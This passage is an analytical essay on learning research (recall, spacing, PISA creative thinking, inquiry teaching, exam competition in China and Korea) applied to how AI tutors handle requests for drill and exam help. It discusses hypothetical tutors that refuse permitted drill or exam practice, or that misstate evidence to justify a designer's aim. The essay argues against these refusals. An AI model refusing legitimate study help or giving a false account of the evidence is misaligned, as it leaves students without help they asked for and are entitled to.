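Psychologists offer several compatible explanations for the benefit of recall. Recalling a fact gives students practice at what an exam requires, which rereading does not. It may also enrich the memory or add ways to retrieve it later. And recall takes effort, which makes it an example of what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls a desirable difficulty, a condition that slows learning now but improves retention later. Roediger and Karpicke suspect that recall works best soon after learning and when students can already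 remember a good deal. If so, quizzing students on facts they have never properly learned would be much less useful.

Spacing means spreading the same amount of practice over several sessions instead of doing it all at once. Murray, Horner and Göbel describe three leading explanations in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*. A later session may make students recall the earlier one, which strengthens their memory of it. Students may give less attention to repetitions close together, because the material still seems fresh. Or the surroundings and the student's state of mind may change between sessions, so that at least one session is more likely to resemble the exam.

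The benefits of retrieval practice and spacing carry over to classrooms. *Retrieval practice consistently benefits student learning* reviews 50 experiments in schools and classrooms with 5,374 participants, and reports that 57% of the measured effects were medium or large. *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings* (2025) found that recall with feedback helped children learn history texts, whether or not the researchers spread out the sessions. For spacing, Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 results from classroom research and found an average benefit of 0.54 standard deviations, which is considerable for a technique that requires no extra study time.

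The evidence is weaker in mathematics. Murray and colleagues found an average benefit from spacing of 0.28 standard deviations across 27 studies. They found only seven studies comparing retrieval practice with restudying. The average benefit in those was 0.18 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero, whereas earlier reviews covering other kinds of material had found a benefit of about 0.5. This may be partly because so few studies exist, and it may also be because restudying mathematics is hard to define. In one experiment they describe, following a worked example, a solution set out step by step, led to better results on an immediate test, while recalling the procedure led to better results on a delayed one, much as with the sea otters. A tutor can therefore quiz a student on biology facts with more confidence than on solving equations, though spacing the practice will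 probably help in both subjects.

### When stored knowledge helps with problems and when drill fails

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. A student who has to work out 7 × 8 in the middle of a problem uses up some of that capacity and may lose track of the rest. Echazarra and colleagues give this as a reason to memorize the multiplication table, even when the goal is to solve advanced problems. Facts also give a student something to reason about. It is difficult to wonder where a tree's mass comes from without knowing that plants take in carbon dioxide.

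Echazarra and colleagues report some agreement that drill should go together with understanding, but much less on how much drill students need. A brain-imaging study they cite found that people shifted from calculating an answer to remembering it after only eight repetitions of a problem. One proposal is to practice an idea after the student understands it and before the teacher introduces the next one. Students would then do some exercises, but not a hundred near-identical ones.

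The students in Malaysia show how practice helps and where it stops helping. Chan and Mousley expected word problems to produce deeper learning than technical exercises, but several students found the harder technical exercises more thought-provoking. The students who eventually did well across the range of exam questions were those who drilled diligently, and most of the class wanted plenty of examples before trying methods of their own. One student liked having a few model solutions to match to each question, but another asked what would happen with a completely new type of problem.

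Drill tends to fail when the student has to decide which knowledge applies. The cues that worked in practice may be missing, or the problem may include irrelevant information or have more than one reasonable answer. A student can correctly recite that the oxygen released in photosynthesis comes from water and still not know what should happen to the bubbles from pondweed when someone moves the lamp away. Murray and colleagues note that retrieval practice can help students with new types of questions, but perhaps not with material they studied and never practiced recalling.

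### When an AI tutor is asked to drill

Suppose the exam candidate from the first section asks an AI tutor to drill the twenty photosynthesis facts every day until the exam. With three weeks left, recalling the facts in several spaced sessions is among the best-supported ways to remember them, and remembering them doesn't prevent the student from understanding them. A tutor could decline because memorizing isn't real learning, and suggest exploring the topic instead, but it would be wrong about how learning works. Declining because anyone can look the facts up would also be a mistake, since the candidate can't do so in the exam, and looking things up interrupts reasoning even when it is allowed.

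A tutor can also make a mistake by simply obeying. If it sends the list every day for the student to reread, it is using the method that led to the least recall after a week in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. It would do better to show the list once, ask for the facts from memory, correct the errors and come back to them some days later. It could also briefly explain why it isn't just sending the list, because the student will probably feel less prepared at first.

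Sometimes the tutor has good reason to hesitate to drill. A student who thinks that *k* is three for quarterly interest needs an explanation first. A candidate who already knows the twenty facts needs practice with problems instead. More drill would fail both students by their own standards, and the tutor can find this out with one or two questions. A tutor that drills a student because the student is Chinese, or refuses to because it assumes Chinese students already memorize too much, relies on the stereotype that Morrison criticizes.

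Other refusals to drill students reflect an aim, such as making them curious, regardless of whether drill works. The tutor trained with Bloom's taxonomy may have such an aim built in. One way to identify these refusals is to ask whether the designers would still want the tutor to refuse if they knew the drill would succeed. If they would, the tutor should not tell the student that drill doesn't work.

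The same applies if the student in Finland asks for drill in the middle of an open project. The tutor can truthfully say that drill would probably help the student remember the facts. Whether to spend the afternoon on drill or on the project depends on what the student and the teacher want from the project.

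## Creativity, inquiry and direct teaching

People who would rather the Finnish student spent the afternoon on the project usually argue either that projects make students more creative or that students understand things better when they find them out for themselves. Researchers have tested both claims.

### What PISA tested

In 2022, PISA added an hour of tasks with no right answer, which some students took alongside the usual tests. The OECD defines creative thinking as the ability to come up with, judge and improve ideas that can lead to original and effective solutions, new knowledge or imaginative expression. According to the OECD's *Measuring creative thinking*, students give two or three different ideas in some of the 32 tasks, give a single original idea in others, and improve someone else's idea in the rest. The tasks cover writing, visual design, social problems and science.

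In one science task, frogs are disappearing from a river downstream of a city, and students suggest two different, testable causes other than pollution. Colder water and a new predator would earn full credit, even if neither is the real cause, because they are plausible and clearly different.

Students then improve an experiment meant to check whether pollution is to blame. Markers give full credit for an original improvement, such as also looking for invasive species. A student who suggests comparing the results with an unaffected group of frogs normally gets only partial credit, because the marking guide lists adding a control as a conventional answer, though many biology teachers would think it the best one. The rule makes sense in a test of originality, which the OECD measures by how few other students have the same idea, but an original improvement doesn't always make for good science.

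Scores run from 0 to 60 and estimate how many points a student would earn on all 32 tasks. The OECD treats a difference of 1 point as small and a difference of 3 as large.

### Notions of creativity the test leaves out

Students of Chinese calligraphy copy models for years before anyone expects a personal style, and many jazz musicians begin by learning famous solos note for note. In these traditions, originality grows out of mastery. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Framework* limits the test to everyday creativity, such as making a good meal from leftovers, and excludes achievements that demand deep expertise. A 15-year-old in the middle of a long apprenticeship could therefore score poorly and still do original work at thirty. The framework accepts that creative work needs some knowledge of the subject, but adds that well-practiced routines can make people reluctant to look beyond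 them.

The test is closer to the view that originality comes first, but it measures only whether an idea is unusual enough for full credit. An idea shared by one student in a thousand scores no higher than one that just meets that threshold. The OECD's *Scoring methods and coding design in the PISA CT Rescoring project* acknowledges that this scoring could not identify the most creative responses in each country.

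Other people think a creative idea should above all be useful to others. PISA requires ideas to be appropriate, but it gives no extra credit for a more useful idea. One task asks students to improve a library ramp for wheelchair users. Using the ramp as a bookshelf counts as original, while adding a conveyor belt to carry people up it counts as conventional, though I suspect most wheelchair users would find the conveyor belt more useful.

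Judges in different countries weigh originality, appropriateness and value differently when they rate creativity. For the OECD's *Seven questions about creativity and creative thinking*, judges in 14 countries and economies rated students' answers again, scoring each for overall creativity and for each of the three qualities. On average, originality had the largest independent influence on the overall score, but in South Korea, Greece, Chile and Colombia, appropriateness did. The Korean result fits the common description of East Asian traditions as placing more weight on whether an idea suits the situation, but the results from the other three countries don't fit a simple East-West contrast.

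### Who scored well

About 140,000 students in 64 countries and economies took the test, according to BOLD's *Why children need creativity*. The table gives average scores from the OECD's *Student performance in creative thinking*. It also compares students' results with those of students anywhere who had similar mathematics or reading scores. "Much" means a gap of roughly 3 points or more.

| System | Score out of 60 | Given mathematics scores | Given reading scores |
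|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 41 | Higher | Much higher |
| South Korea | 38 | Higher | Much higher |
| Canada | 38 | Much higher | Much higher |
| Finland | 36 | Much higher | Much higher |
| Estonia | 36 | Higher | Higher |
| OECD average | 33 | – | – |
| Taiwan | 33 | Lower | Lower |
| Hong Kong | 32 | Lower | Lower |
| Macao | 32 | Much lower | Much lower |

Canada and Hong Kong missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards, so their figures are less certain.

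Creative thinking and academic performance tend to go together, according to the OECD's *New PISA results on Creative Thinking* (2024). About half of the students in the top fifth for mathematics were also in the top fifth for creative thinking, compared with the one fifth expected if the two were unrelated. Very few students below the baseline level in mathematics excelled in creative thinking. However, about half of the students who excelled in creative thinking did not excel academically.

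Of the eight school systems compared earlier, only Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Estonia took part. Mainland China, India, Japan and England have no results, so the test can't show whether the systems that exam critics most often mention produce less creative students.

The tasks may also suit some cultures better than others. In *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment*, Cen, Bokhove and McIntyre checked whether equally able students from ten groups of countries could expect the same credit on each of 30 tasks. On 25 tasks, at least one group did noticeably better or worse than the English-speaking group. Fourteen tasks worked differently for the group they call Confucian Asia, 11 of them in its favor. The scores of Singapore and South Korea may therefore be slightly too high, and a Western slant in the tasks is unlikely to explain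 the weak results in Hong Kong and Macao.

### Do exams suppress creativity?

Critics of exam-driven schooling often argue that it suppresses creativity and that AI tutors should therefore push students to explore. This argument depends on four claims: that students in exam-driven systems are less creative, that exams are the reason, that exploration would make them more creative, and that a tutor should provide it.

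Singapore and South Korea are strong evidence against the claim that students in exam-driven systems are generally less creative. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan offer some support for it, since their students did worse in creative thinking than their mathematics and reading scores would predict. Singapore and South Korea may have done well because they had already loosened their schooling. South Korea introduced a semester without exams in middle schools nationwide in 2016, early enough to reach the students who took the 2022 test. But Hong Kong has a reputation for reform too. *Do School Activities Foster Creative Thinking?* (Hernández-Ramos and Araya, 2025) lists it with Singapore, Finland and Australia among places that have made significant progress in teaching creative and critical thinking.

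Exams could plausibly be the reason, because time spent on past papers leaves less time for open problems. The OECD itself states that the pressures of standardized testing often reduce opportunities for creative thinking in schoolwork. But fewer opportunities at school do not necessarily leave students less able to think creatively. High-stakes exams alone also can't explain the 9-point gap between Hong Kong's and Singapore's scores, since both have such exams and large tutoring industries. That gap is three times what the OECD considers a large difference.

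The evidence that exploration makes students more creative is mixed. In *PISA 2022 Results (Volume III)*, students whose teachers encourage original answers scored slightly higher in creative thinking, even after the OECD adjusted for their backgrounds and their mathematics and reading scores. Students who took part in activities such as art, drama or programming once a week scored higher than those who did so rarely or every day. Hernández-Ramos and Araya found that, across countries, more participation in such activities went with lower creative thinking scores, even after they adjusted for other PISA results. These findings count against assuming that more participation is always better, but they don't show that the activities make students less creative. Schools with struggling students may offer more activities, and students in different countries may mean different things by a creative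 writing class.

When the OECD had judges rate students' answers again, about half of the students who had to give two or three different ideas produced at least one creative idea, although nobody had asked them to be creative. When students had to give a single original idea, only a quarter of the answers were creative. Extra attempts could account for most of this difference. If each idea has a one-in-four chance of being creative, two ideas give a 44% chance of at least one success and three give 58%. Asking for three different ideas may still be a good habit for a tutor, since it takes little effort and gives the student more chances.

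Whether a tutor should provide exploration depends partly on the aims of education, which PISA results cannot settle. Someone could accept that Korean students are creative and still want them to have more freedom. But the 2022 results do undermine the assumption a tutor might make that a student from an exam-driven system lacks creativity and needs exploration as a remedy.

### The case for explaining first

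The other reason for preferring the project is that students understand what they discover. Supporters of direct instruction and supporters of inquiry-based teaching have long disagreed about this. In direct instruction, the teacher explains and demonstrates before students practice. In inquiry-based teaching, students investigate a question before the teacher gives the answer, if the teacher gives it at all.

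The best-known case against inquiry is Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), which starts with the limits of working memory, where people consciously process information. Working memory holds about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and loses nearly all of them within 30 seconds unless people rehearse them. People may manage only two or three when they have to use them. These limits disappear for knowledge already in long-term memory. For example, expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look much better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

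Searching for a solution uses working memory that is then unavailable for learning, so a student can search for a long time and remember little afterward. A beginner investigating photosynthesis in pondweed has to think about the distance to the lamp, the number of bubbles, what the bubbles contain and whether the lamp is also warming the water. The student may finish the afternoon with a page of numbers and no better understanding of photosynthesis. Kirschner and colleagues accept, however, that the advantage of guidance begins to fade once students know enough to guide themselves.

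They also object to teaching science by having students imitate scientists. Researchers can draw on years of knowledge that students are still trying to acquire through their investigations.

Their argument depends on two contestable choices. They define learning as a change in long-term memory, so a lesson that makes a student curious without teaching a fact or skill hardly counts. They also treat discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry as essentially the same minimally guided method.

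Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) criticize the second choice in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*. They agree that beginners learn little when teachers leave them alone, but deny that good inquiry teaching leaves them alone. Teachers provide scaffolding, temporary support such as prompts, a task broken into steps, or a short explanation when students need one. In the pondweed lesson, a teacher could supply a results table, warn students about the heat of the lamp and explain the gas in the bubbles. Students would then have less to keep in mind at once, which answers much of the objection about working memory.

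### Why the evidence has not ended the dispute

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair test. In *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, a reply to critics, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) insist on randomized experiments that change one variable at a time. Inquiry programs often give schools new materials and teacher training along with a new style of lesson, so if students improve, nobody can be sure which change helped.

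The same disagreement returned in 2022, when Zhang, Kirschner, Cobern and Sweller published *There is an Evidence Crisis in Science Educational Policy*. They argue that policy documents recommending inquiry rely on evaluations of whole programs and neglect controlled experiments and large surveys, which are much less favorable to inquiry. De Jong and colleagues (2023) reply in *Let's talk evidence* that this reading of the research is selective. They argue that guided inquiry often produces better conceptual understanding than direct instruction, that direct instruction is better in some situations, and that teachers should combine the two.

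A controlled experiment can show whether explaining first helps in one lesson, but a teacher planning a whole year also needs to know whether students stay interested. An evaluation of a whole program can show that a school would benefit from adopting it without showing whether the inquiry itself caused the benefit.

The largest set of trials in this area tested whole programs. *Effect of Inquiry and Problem Based Pedagogy on Learning* (Bando, Näslund-Hadley and Gertler, 2019) combines ten randomized trials in Argentina, Belize, Paraguay and Peru, with 17,006 children in preschool and third and fourth grade. In the program classes, children worked together on real-life problems, developed explanations and discussed their ideas. The other classes kept their usual teaching. After seven months, children in the programs scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.14 higher in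 science. A gain of 0.18 would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. After four years, the differences were 0.39 in mathematics and 0.23 in science. Boys benefited substantially more than girls.

These results are good evidence that such programs can improve on ordinary lessons, even for young children, who should struggle if the working-memory argument is right. They are weaker evidence against direct instruction, because ordinary lessons may not be good direct instruction. If students spent most of the usual lesson copying from the board, clear explanations and well-chosen practice might have beaten it too.

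### Trying first and learning the method afterward

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, has tested a method he calls productive failure, which combines inquiry and direct teaching. Students first attempt a problem that they can start but probably can't solve. The teacher then explains the standard solution by comparing it with their attempts.

One of his problems gives students the yearly goal totals of several soccer players and asks who has been the most consistent. Students draw graphs, compare the highest and lowest years, or add up the changes from one year to the next. Hardly anyone invents the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. But by the time the teacher introduces it, the students have seen the problems with simpler measures, such as how the difference between the best and worst years ignores every year in between.

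In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Kapur ran randomized experiments with ninth graders in India, comparing students who tried to solve a problem before being taught with students who were taught first and solved problems afterward. Both groups learned to carry out the calculation well, but those who tried the problem first understood the concept better and did better on unfamiliar problems.

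*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. On average, students who solved problems first did 0.36 standard deviations better than students who were taught first, and the advantage was often larger when the lessons closely followed Kapur's design. For children in second to fifth grade, teaching first worked better. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) also found that teaching first worked better for primary school students learning material with many parts to consider together.

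The searching for a solution that Kirschner and colleagues regard as wasted can evidently help older students if an explanation follows. Productive failure doesn't support using a tutor that keeps asking questions and never explains. Japan's problem-first mathematics lessons have a similar structure and exist alongside competitive exams, so a tutor can prepare students for exams and still let them try problems first.

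### Matching the method to the student

A tutor should usually explain first and show a worked example when a student knows almost nothing about a topic. This matters most for young children and for procedures with many steps. If the Finnish student has never studied photosynthesis, a short explanation before the pondweed experiment will probably make the experiment more worthwhile. The trials in Latin America show that young children can also learn well through problems, but they did so in classes with a teacher and other children, which is quite different from learning alone with a chatbot.

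Trying a problem before hearing the explanation best suits a teenager who knows enough to make a serious attempt but has not yet met the concept. The tutor could ask where a tree's mass comes from, let the student propose two or three answers, and then explain how carbon dioxide and water become sugar, referring to those answers. This approach is most valuable when the student needs to understand the concept or use it in a new setting. If they only need to carry out a calculation, Kapur's experiments suggest that it matters much less whether the attempt or the explanation comes first.

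Students who already know a topic well need less guidance, and detailed explanations can get in their way by making them process what they already know. They are also the most likely to benefit from an open investigation. The exam candidate in China may know photosynthesis well but be a complete beginner in genetics, so a tutor would need to change its approach between topics.

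## Should a tutor serve the exam?

A tutor that can explain genetics well to the candidate in China still has to decide how far the exam should shape its help. It could stick to the syllabus, work through past papers and skip whatever earns no marks. Or it could teach biology for its own sake and treat the exam as one of several uses for that knowledge.

### The argument for helping

The argument for helping with exams has three premises: the exam will affect the student's life, the student has asked for help with it, and a tutor that withholds help harms the student for the sake of a reform the student cannot make. People who think exams distort education can accept all three premises, because all three can be true even if the exam is a bad one.

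In China, a few marks can change what a graduate earns. The government sets a minimum score for applying to roughly 100 elite colleges, which take about 5% of students each year. *Just Above the Exam Cutoff Score* (Jia and Li, 2021) compares people who scored just above this cutoff with people who scored just below it. The two groups should be similar in ability and family background, so the cutoff is the most likely reason for any abrupt difference between them later. Jia and Li used surveys of about 40,000 college graduates, conducted between 2010 and 2015, and selected the 10,335 who had scored within 20 points of the cutoff on the 750-point exam.

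Scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of entering an elite college by only 16 to 18 percentage points, because most elite colleges fill up with students who scored well above it. Graduates who had scored above the cutoff also got first-job offers that paid 5.2% to 9.7% more. If elite colleges account for that whole difference, attending one raises monthly pay by 28% to 45%. Jia and Li found no clear evidence that these students used their time differently in college or earned more certificates, so part of the higher pay may come from the college's name and the people students meet there.

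These graduates took the exam more than a decade ago, and the results apply only to students near the cutoff. Biology was worth 90 of the 750 points, so questions on photosynthesis could be worth a handful of marks at most. Those marks may matter a great deal to a student two points short of the cutoff, but they hardly matter to one 80 points above it.

A student's request for exam practice matters because practice takes time from other things, and a 17-year-old with three weeks until the exam presumably knows that. The tutor can question the student's method, such as rereading a list, while accepting the goal. But this reasoning doesn't justify a tutor that turns every question about plants into exam practice when nobody has asked for it. Whether parents or the state may overrule the student is a separate question about authority.

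The premise about harm depends on what happens after a refusal. The student still takes the exam, less well prepared and competing against others who found help elsewhere. A company that refused exam help to all its users would only put them behind students with human tutors or another company's program. Asking a student to attempt a problem before showing the solution is different because it is usually a way of helping.

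### When one student's gain is another's loss

When places are limited, exam scores are a positional good, meaning that a score's value to one student depends on how others rank. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) attributes this definition to the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it slightly differently, for scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as the elite college places that students use exam scores to compete for.

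Suppose candidates A, B, C and D score 600, 590, 580 and 570, and a college has two places. The table shows what happens when a tutor adds 25 points to some or all of the scores.

| Candidate | No extra help | All four gain 25 | Only C and D gain 25 | All but B gain 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, admitted | 625, admitted | 600, admitted | 625, admitted |
| B | 590, admitted | 615, admitted | 590, rejected | 590, rejected |
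| C | 580, rejected | 605, rejected | 605, admitted | 605, admitted |
| D | 570, rejected | 595, rejected | 595, rejected | 595, rejected |

If all four gain 25 points, A and B still get the places. The lowest successful score rises from 590 to 615, and everyone has given up some evenings to gain the extra points.

If only C and D gain the points, C overtakes both A and B and takes B's place, even though B did no worse than before. D also overtakes B but still has no place. Whether this is unfair to B depends on where B's original lead came from. If B's parents had bought a coaching course that C's parents couldn't afford, the free points may have corrected an unfair advantage.

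The last column shows why refusing to help one student harms that student. If tutors help everyone except B, perhaps because B's tutor considers the competition pointless, B drops from second to last and the competition continues. Families can therefore agree that the preparation is wasteful and still keep paying for it.

In the example so far, the 25 points matter only for admission. But if the students earned them by learning genetics, all four now know more genetics, including the two the college rejected. Halliday (2016), in *Private education, positional goods, and the arms race problem*, distinguishes education's role in screening people from its role in preparing children for adult life, and argues that markets in education upset the balance between the two.

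Brighouse and Swift think the positional side gives a qualified reason for "leveling down", or reducing what better-off students receive even when nobody else receives more. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, objects that they overlook the benefits that don't depend on rank. The objection is strong for a tutor. Refusing exam help to all four candidates would save them time and leave the admissions result unchanged, but they would know less biology unless they used that time to learn it another way.

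### What the competition costs

Some of the best evidence that families spend more on tutoring when other families do comes from South Korea, where regions changed their late-night curfews on private cram schools at different times. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) uses these changes to study what happened when richer families spent less. Poorer families then spent less too. The curfews themselves can't easily explain this, because far fewer of the poorer families' children attended cram schools late at night. The more likely reason is that poorer parents felt less pressure to keep up with richer ones.

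The poorest fifth of Korean families in their data spent 8.4% of their income per child on private education, compared with 5.1% for the richest fifth. Over 80% of Seoul parents who pay for tutoring reported stress about the cost, but fewer than 5% planned to spend less, according to Edaily's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026). We would expect this if each family fears the outcome in the last column of the table.

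Kim and colleagues also built a model of the Korean economy to test remedies. The mix of policies that was best for today's parents, including a 22% tax on education spending, cut that spending by 39% but left later generations with fewer skills. At least in their model, tutoring is partly competition and partly real learning, and a tax can't reduce the competition without also reducing the learning.

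Exams can also narrow what students learn. *Central exit exams improve student outcomes* (Woessmann, 2018) reviews research on central exams, which an outside body sets for every school in a system. It describes a German study in which such exams improved students' knowledge of the curriculum but not their results on a separate test of mathematical literacy. Another study found that students under central exams did better in mathematics but enjoyed it less. An AI tutor that follows the exam closely could worsen both problems, since it can supply unlimited practice questions.

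Stress is another concern. Ding, Lei and colleagues' *When the Load Lightens* cites PISA 2015 figures showing that about 66% of students across OECD countries report significant stress over grades, and more than half feel severe anxiety in exams even when they are well prepared. They calculate that students in China study for nearly ten hours a day on average. Surveys like these can't separate the exam's effect from that of parents, schools or adolescence. Researchers have a better chance of doing so when a government suddenly reduces the pressure, as China's did in 2021.

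### China's restrictions on private tutoring

In July 2021, China's central authorities issued the "Double Reduction" policy to reduce homework and private tutoring in grades 1 to 9. It banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, stopped tutoring companies from raising money on the stock market, and required weekday online lessons to end by 9 p.m. Schools could not assign written homework in grades 1 and 2, and could assign at most 60 minutes a day in grades 3 to 6 and 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9.

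The number of tutoring institutions fell 83.8% by the end of the first semester. In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that China lost more than three million job openings in four months. The effect on families is harder to establish, and two careful studies disagree about it.

Ding and colleagues used a nationally representative household survey to compare students in grades 1 to 9 with senior high students, whom the policy didn't cover, before and after the policy began. Among the younger students, tutoring fell by an hour a week and families spent less on it. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.079 standard deviations, a small average change, and the share of students with at least mild depression fell by 2.2 percentage points. The improvement was larger in lower-income households.

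For *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed families online and compared cities that enforced the policy more or less strictly, as measured by the number of official documents and news articles about enforcement. Stricter enforcement made children more likely to have private tutoring, mostly one-to-one, and raised what families spent. Children's results didn't change on average, but they fell in the poorest quarter of households, which didn't buy more tutoring. Parents in those households spent much more time helping with schoolwork, but this didn't make up the difference.

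Each comparison could mislead. Ding and colleagues cover only the first year, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have affected younger and older students differently. Families may also hesitate to tell a national survey about tutoring that the state has just restricted. In the other study, the cities that enforced the policy hardest may have been those where families were already turning to more tutoring. Some tutoring certainly went underground. *Parental heuristics and demand for private tutoring* (2025) reports that parents kept buying it through hidden channels at higher prices. Many families may therefore have bought fewer hours but paid more for each.

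Students still slept too little after the policy. *Unintended Consequences of China's 'Double Reduction' Policy*, a separate paper from Liu and colleagues' similarly titled one, reports average sleep of 7.65 hours for primary students and 7.48 for middle school students. The education ministry calls for 10 and 9. The paper offers little evidence about causes, but the senior high and college entrance exams remained in place.

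The restrictions suggest that an AI tutor probably couldn't calm the competition by declining to take part. A national government closed most of an industry, and many parents looked for substitutes because the number of good university places hadn't changed. A tutor that refused to help would have far less power over the competition. Its refusal would also remove the cheapest kind of help first, leaving one-to-one lessons to those who can pay for them. But if Ding and colleagues are right that lighter pressure makes students happier, there is still a case for government reform, even if tutors shouldn't refuse to help.

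### What common exams do well

A tutor that serves an exam also supports a system with some advantages, one of which is that it limits favoritism. When every candidate answers the same questions and strangers mark the answers, a headteacher's friendship with a family counts for less. Woessmann argues that comparable grades also make employers and universities less dependent on family connections and short interviews. In Germany, a one-standard-deviation improvement in grades went with about 6% higher earnings for people from states with central exams, but less than 2% for people from other states, presumably because employers trusted the central exam grades more.

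The exam also measures more than a willingness to drill. Bai, Jia and colleagues (2021) report in *Gaokao, Ability, and Occupation Choice* that scores on the gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, predict later success both in paid jobs and in running a firm. This doesn't show that preparing for the exam creates the ability, since students who would have succeeded anyway may also score well.

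Across countries, students in school systems with central exams also tend to achieve more, by as much as a whole grade level, according to Woessmann. Comparisons within Germany are more convincing, because its states are much more alike than countries are. Until the early 2000s, only seven of its sixteen states had central exams, and students in those states did better. Researchers then compared mathematics, which most of these states examined centrally, with science, which most did not, and later followed states as they introduced central exams. Both methods suggested that the exams themselves raised achievement.

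This evidence is about whether a school system has a common exam. Woessmann's examples include England, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose exams differ enormously in how much they decide. The German results do not imply that a country gains from a fourth hour of evening practice, or that one exam should settle a person's future.

Even when all students take the same exam, some families can pay for coaching, and a free AI tutor might help those who can't. Rich families in China have kept their advantage since 2021 through private tutors and international schools, while poorer families see education as the only bridge to a better life, according to Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). If a tutor mainly reaches students like C and D, who had no coaching, it narrows the gap. If A and B use it more or have a better version,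 it could widen the gap. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), a teacher at a county high school in Shandong says that equipment and teachers' understanding are both serious obstacles in schools like theirs. All this assumes that AI tutors raise scores, which trials have to establish.

### AI before the 2026 college entrance exam

Some Chinese students already use AI to study for exams. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) describes Wang Yuxin, a final-year student in Tianjin, who photographed the questions she had got wrong and asked an AI tool to break down the knowledge behind them, point out common traps and write similar questions. She found that it sometimes gave wrong steps for unusual physics problems and formulaic answers on Chinese literature, so she checked it against textbooks and her teachers' explanations.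 A teacher at her school thought AI worked well for disciplined students who tried the problems first, but that those who copied the answers would finish their homework sooner and build up gaps in their knowledge.

On June 2, 2026, days before the exam, the education ministry warned families about questions "predicted" by AI or by supposedly famous teachers (text in 郑, 2026, *教育部发布2026年高考预警信息*). Sellers posed as members of the team that writes the exam, charged high prices for "secret" papers, and in some cases took a deposit and disappeared. The ministry argued that recent exams are designed to counter prediction and set formulas, and put more weight on reasoning and key abilities. It said that students who spend their energy on predicted papers disrupt their own preparation.

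The ministry has an interest in saying that nobody can predict its exam, but Wang Yuxin also thought AI couldn't predict it precisely. Beijing Youth Daily's *高考在即 警惕押题短视频误导考生* (2026) found short videos in which an AI imitation of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known education adviser who had died in March, announced the year's essay topics. Most of the accounts posting such videos were selling books, and they can profit from parents' fear even if every prediction is wrong. One mother said she was afraid both of missing something important and of wasting her child's last weeks before the exam on a bad guess.

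AI companies also refused one kind of exam help. According to Shan, Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, was due to stop answering photographed questions during the exam. This refusal is consistent with the argument for helping, because a student who gets answers during the exam earns a score that doesn't show what they know and takes a place from someone who followed the rules.

After the exam, students compete for university places through the choices they list on their applications. More than ten million people used Baidu's AI application assistant on a single day in June 2025, Xinhua reports, while private consultants charge thousands of yuan or more for one-to-one advice. A free assistant seems to help families who can't pay for a consultant, but experts warned in 2026 that reliance on such tools could produce a surge of similar applications, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn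 against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026). If most applicants get the same tip about an overlooked course, the tip is no longer useful.

### Subject, technique and guesswork

"Exam help" can mean teaching the tested subject, teaching exam technique, or guessing which questions will appear. The argument for helping is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Of the ways a tutor can serve an exam, teaching the subject is the easiest to defend. A tutor might explain why pondweed produces more bubbles as a lamp moves closer, and why, past a certain point, moving it closer makes no difference. The student can use this in the exam and afterward. If every candidate learns it, the ranking may stay the same, but the learning isn't wasted. The syllabus restricts what the student learns, though much less if the exam tests reasoning.

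Exam technique includes pacing oneself, noticing that a question asks for two reasons, and knowing how much working to show. Teaching some of this makes the exam fairer. A student who understands photosynthesis but has never seen a past paper may lose marks for reasons unrelated to biology, while richer classmates have probably learned these habits from a coach. An hour or two of teaching can correct that. After that, more technique almost only helps a student outrank others, because a trick for eliminating wrong options is worth very little once everyone knows it and has few uses outside exams.

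Guessing the questions is the hardest to justify, even on the student's own terms. A tutor can truthfully say that photosynthesis has come up often and, as part of ordinary planning, deserves more time than a rare topic. But telling a student that photosynthesis will be on this year's exam, so they can skip genetics, risks their marks on a prediction the tutor has no inside knowledge to support. The student loses marks and study time if the guess is wrong, and even a correct guess produces a score that overstates what they know. A tutor that declines to make such predictions, and explains why, isn't withholding anything useful.

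The case for exam help is also weaker when little depends on the test. Chinese schools still hold routine exams that don't affect admission, and a tutor has less reason to put preparing for one of those ahead of a ten-year-old's questions about frogs. The case is weaker, too, when more practice would hurt the student who asks for it. A candidate who wants another thirty questions at one in the morning would probably score better after some sleep, and the tutor can tell them so and offer to continue the next day.

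## What AI tutors do to learning

People who want AI tutors to help with exams assume that the tutors raise scores, and people who want tutors to ask questions assume that students learn more by answering them. Researchers can test both assumptions by randomly assigning students to different kinds of tutor or to none, then comparing the groups. The results depend heavily on what they measure and when.

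### What a trial can measure

Suppose half of a biology class gets an AI tutor for a week's work on photosynthesis. The easiest outcome to collect is the practice score, which students earn while they have the tutor. It measures the quality of the work, but the tutor may have done much of it. An unassisted test, which students take without the tutor, is better evidence of what they have learned. Students who take it the same afternoon may still remember things they will have forgotten in a week, as happened with the passage about sea otters, so some researchers add a delayed test.

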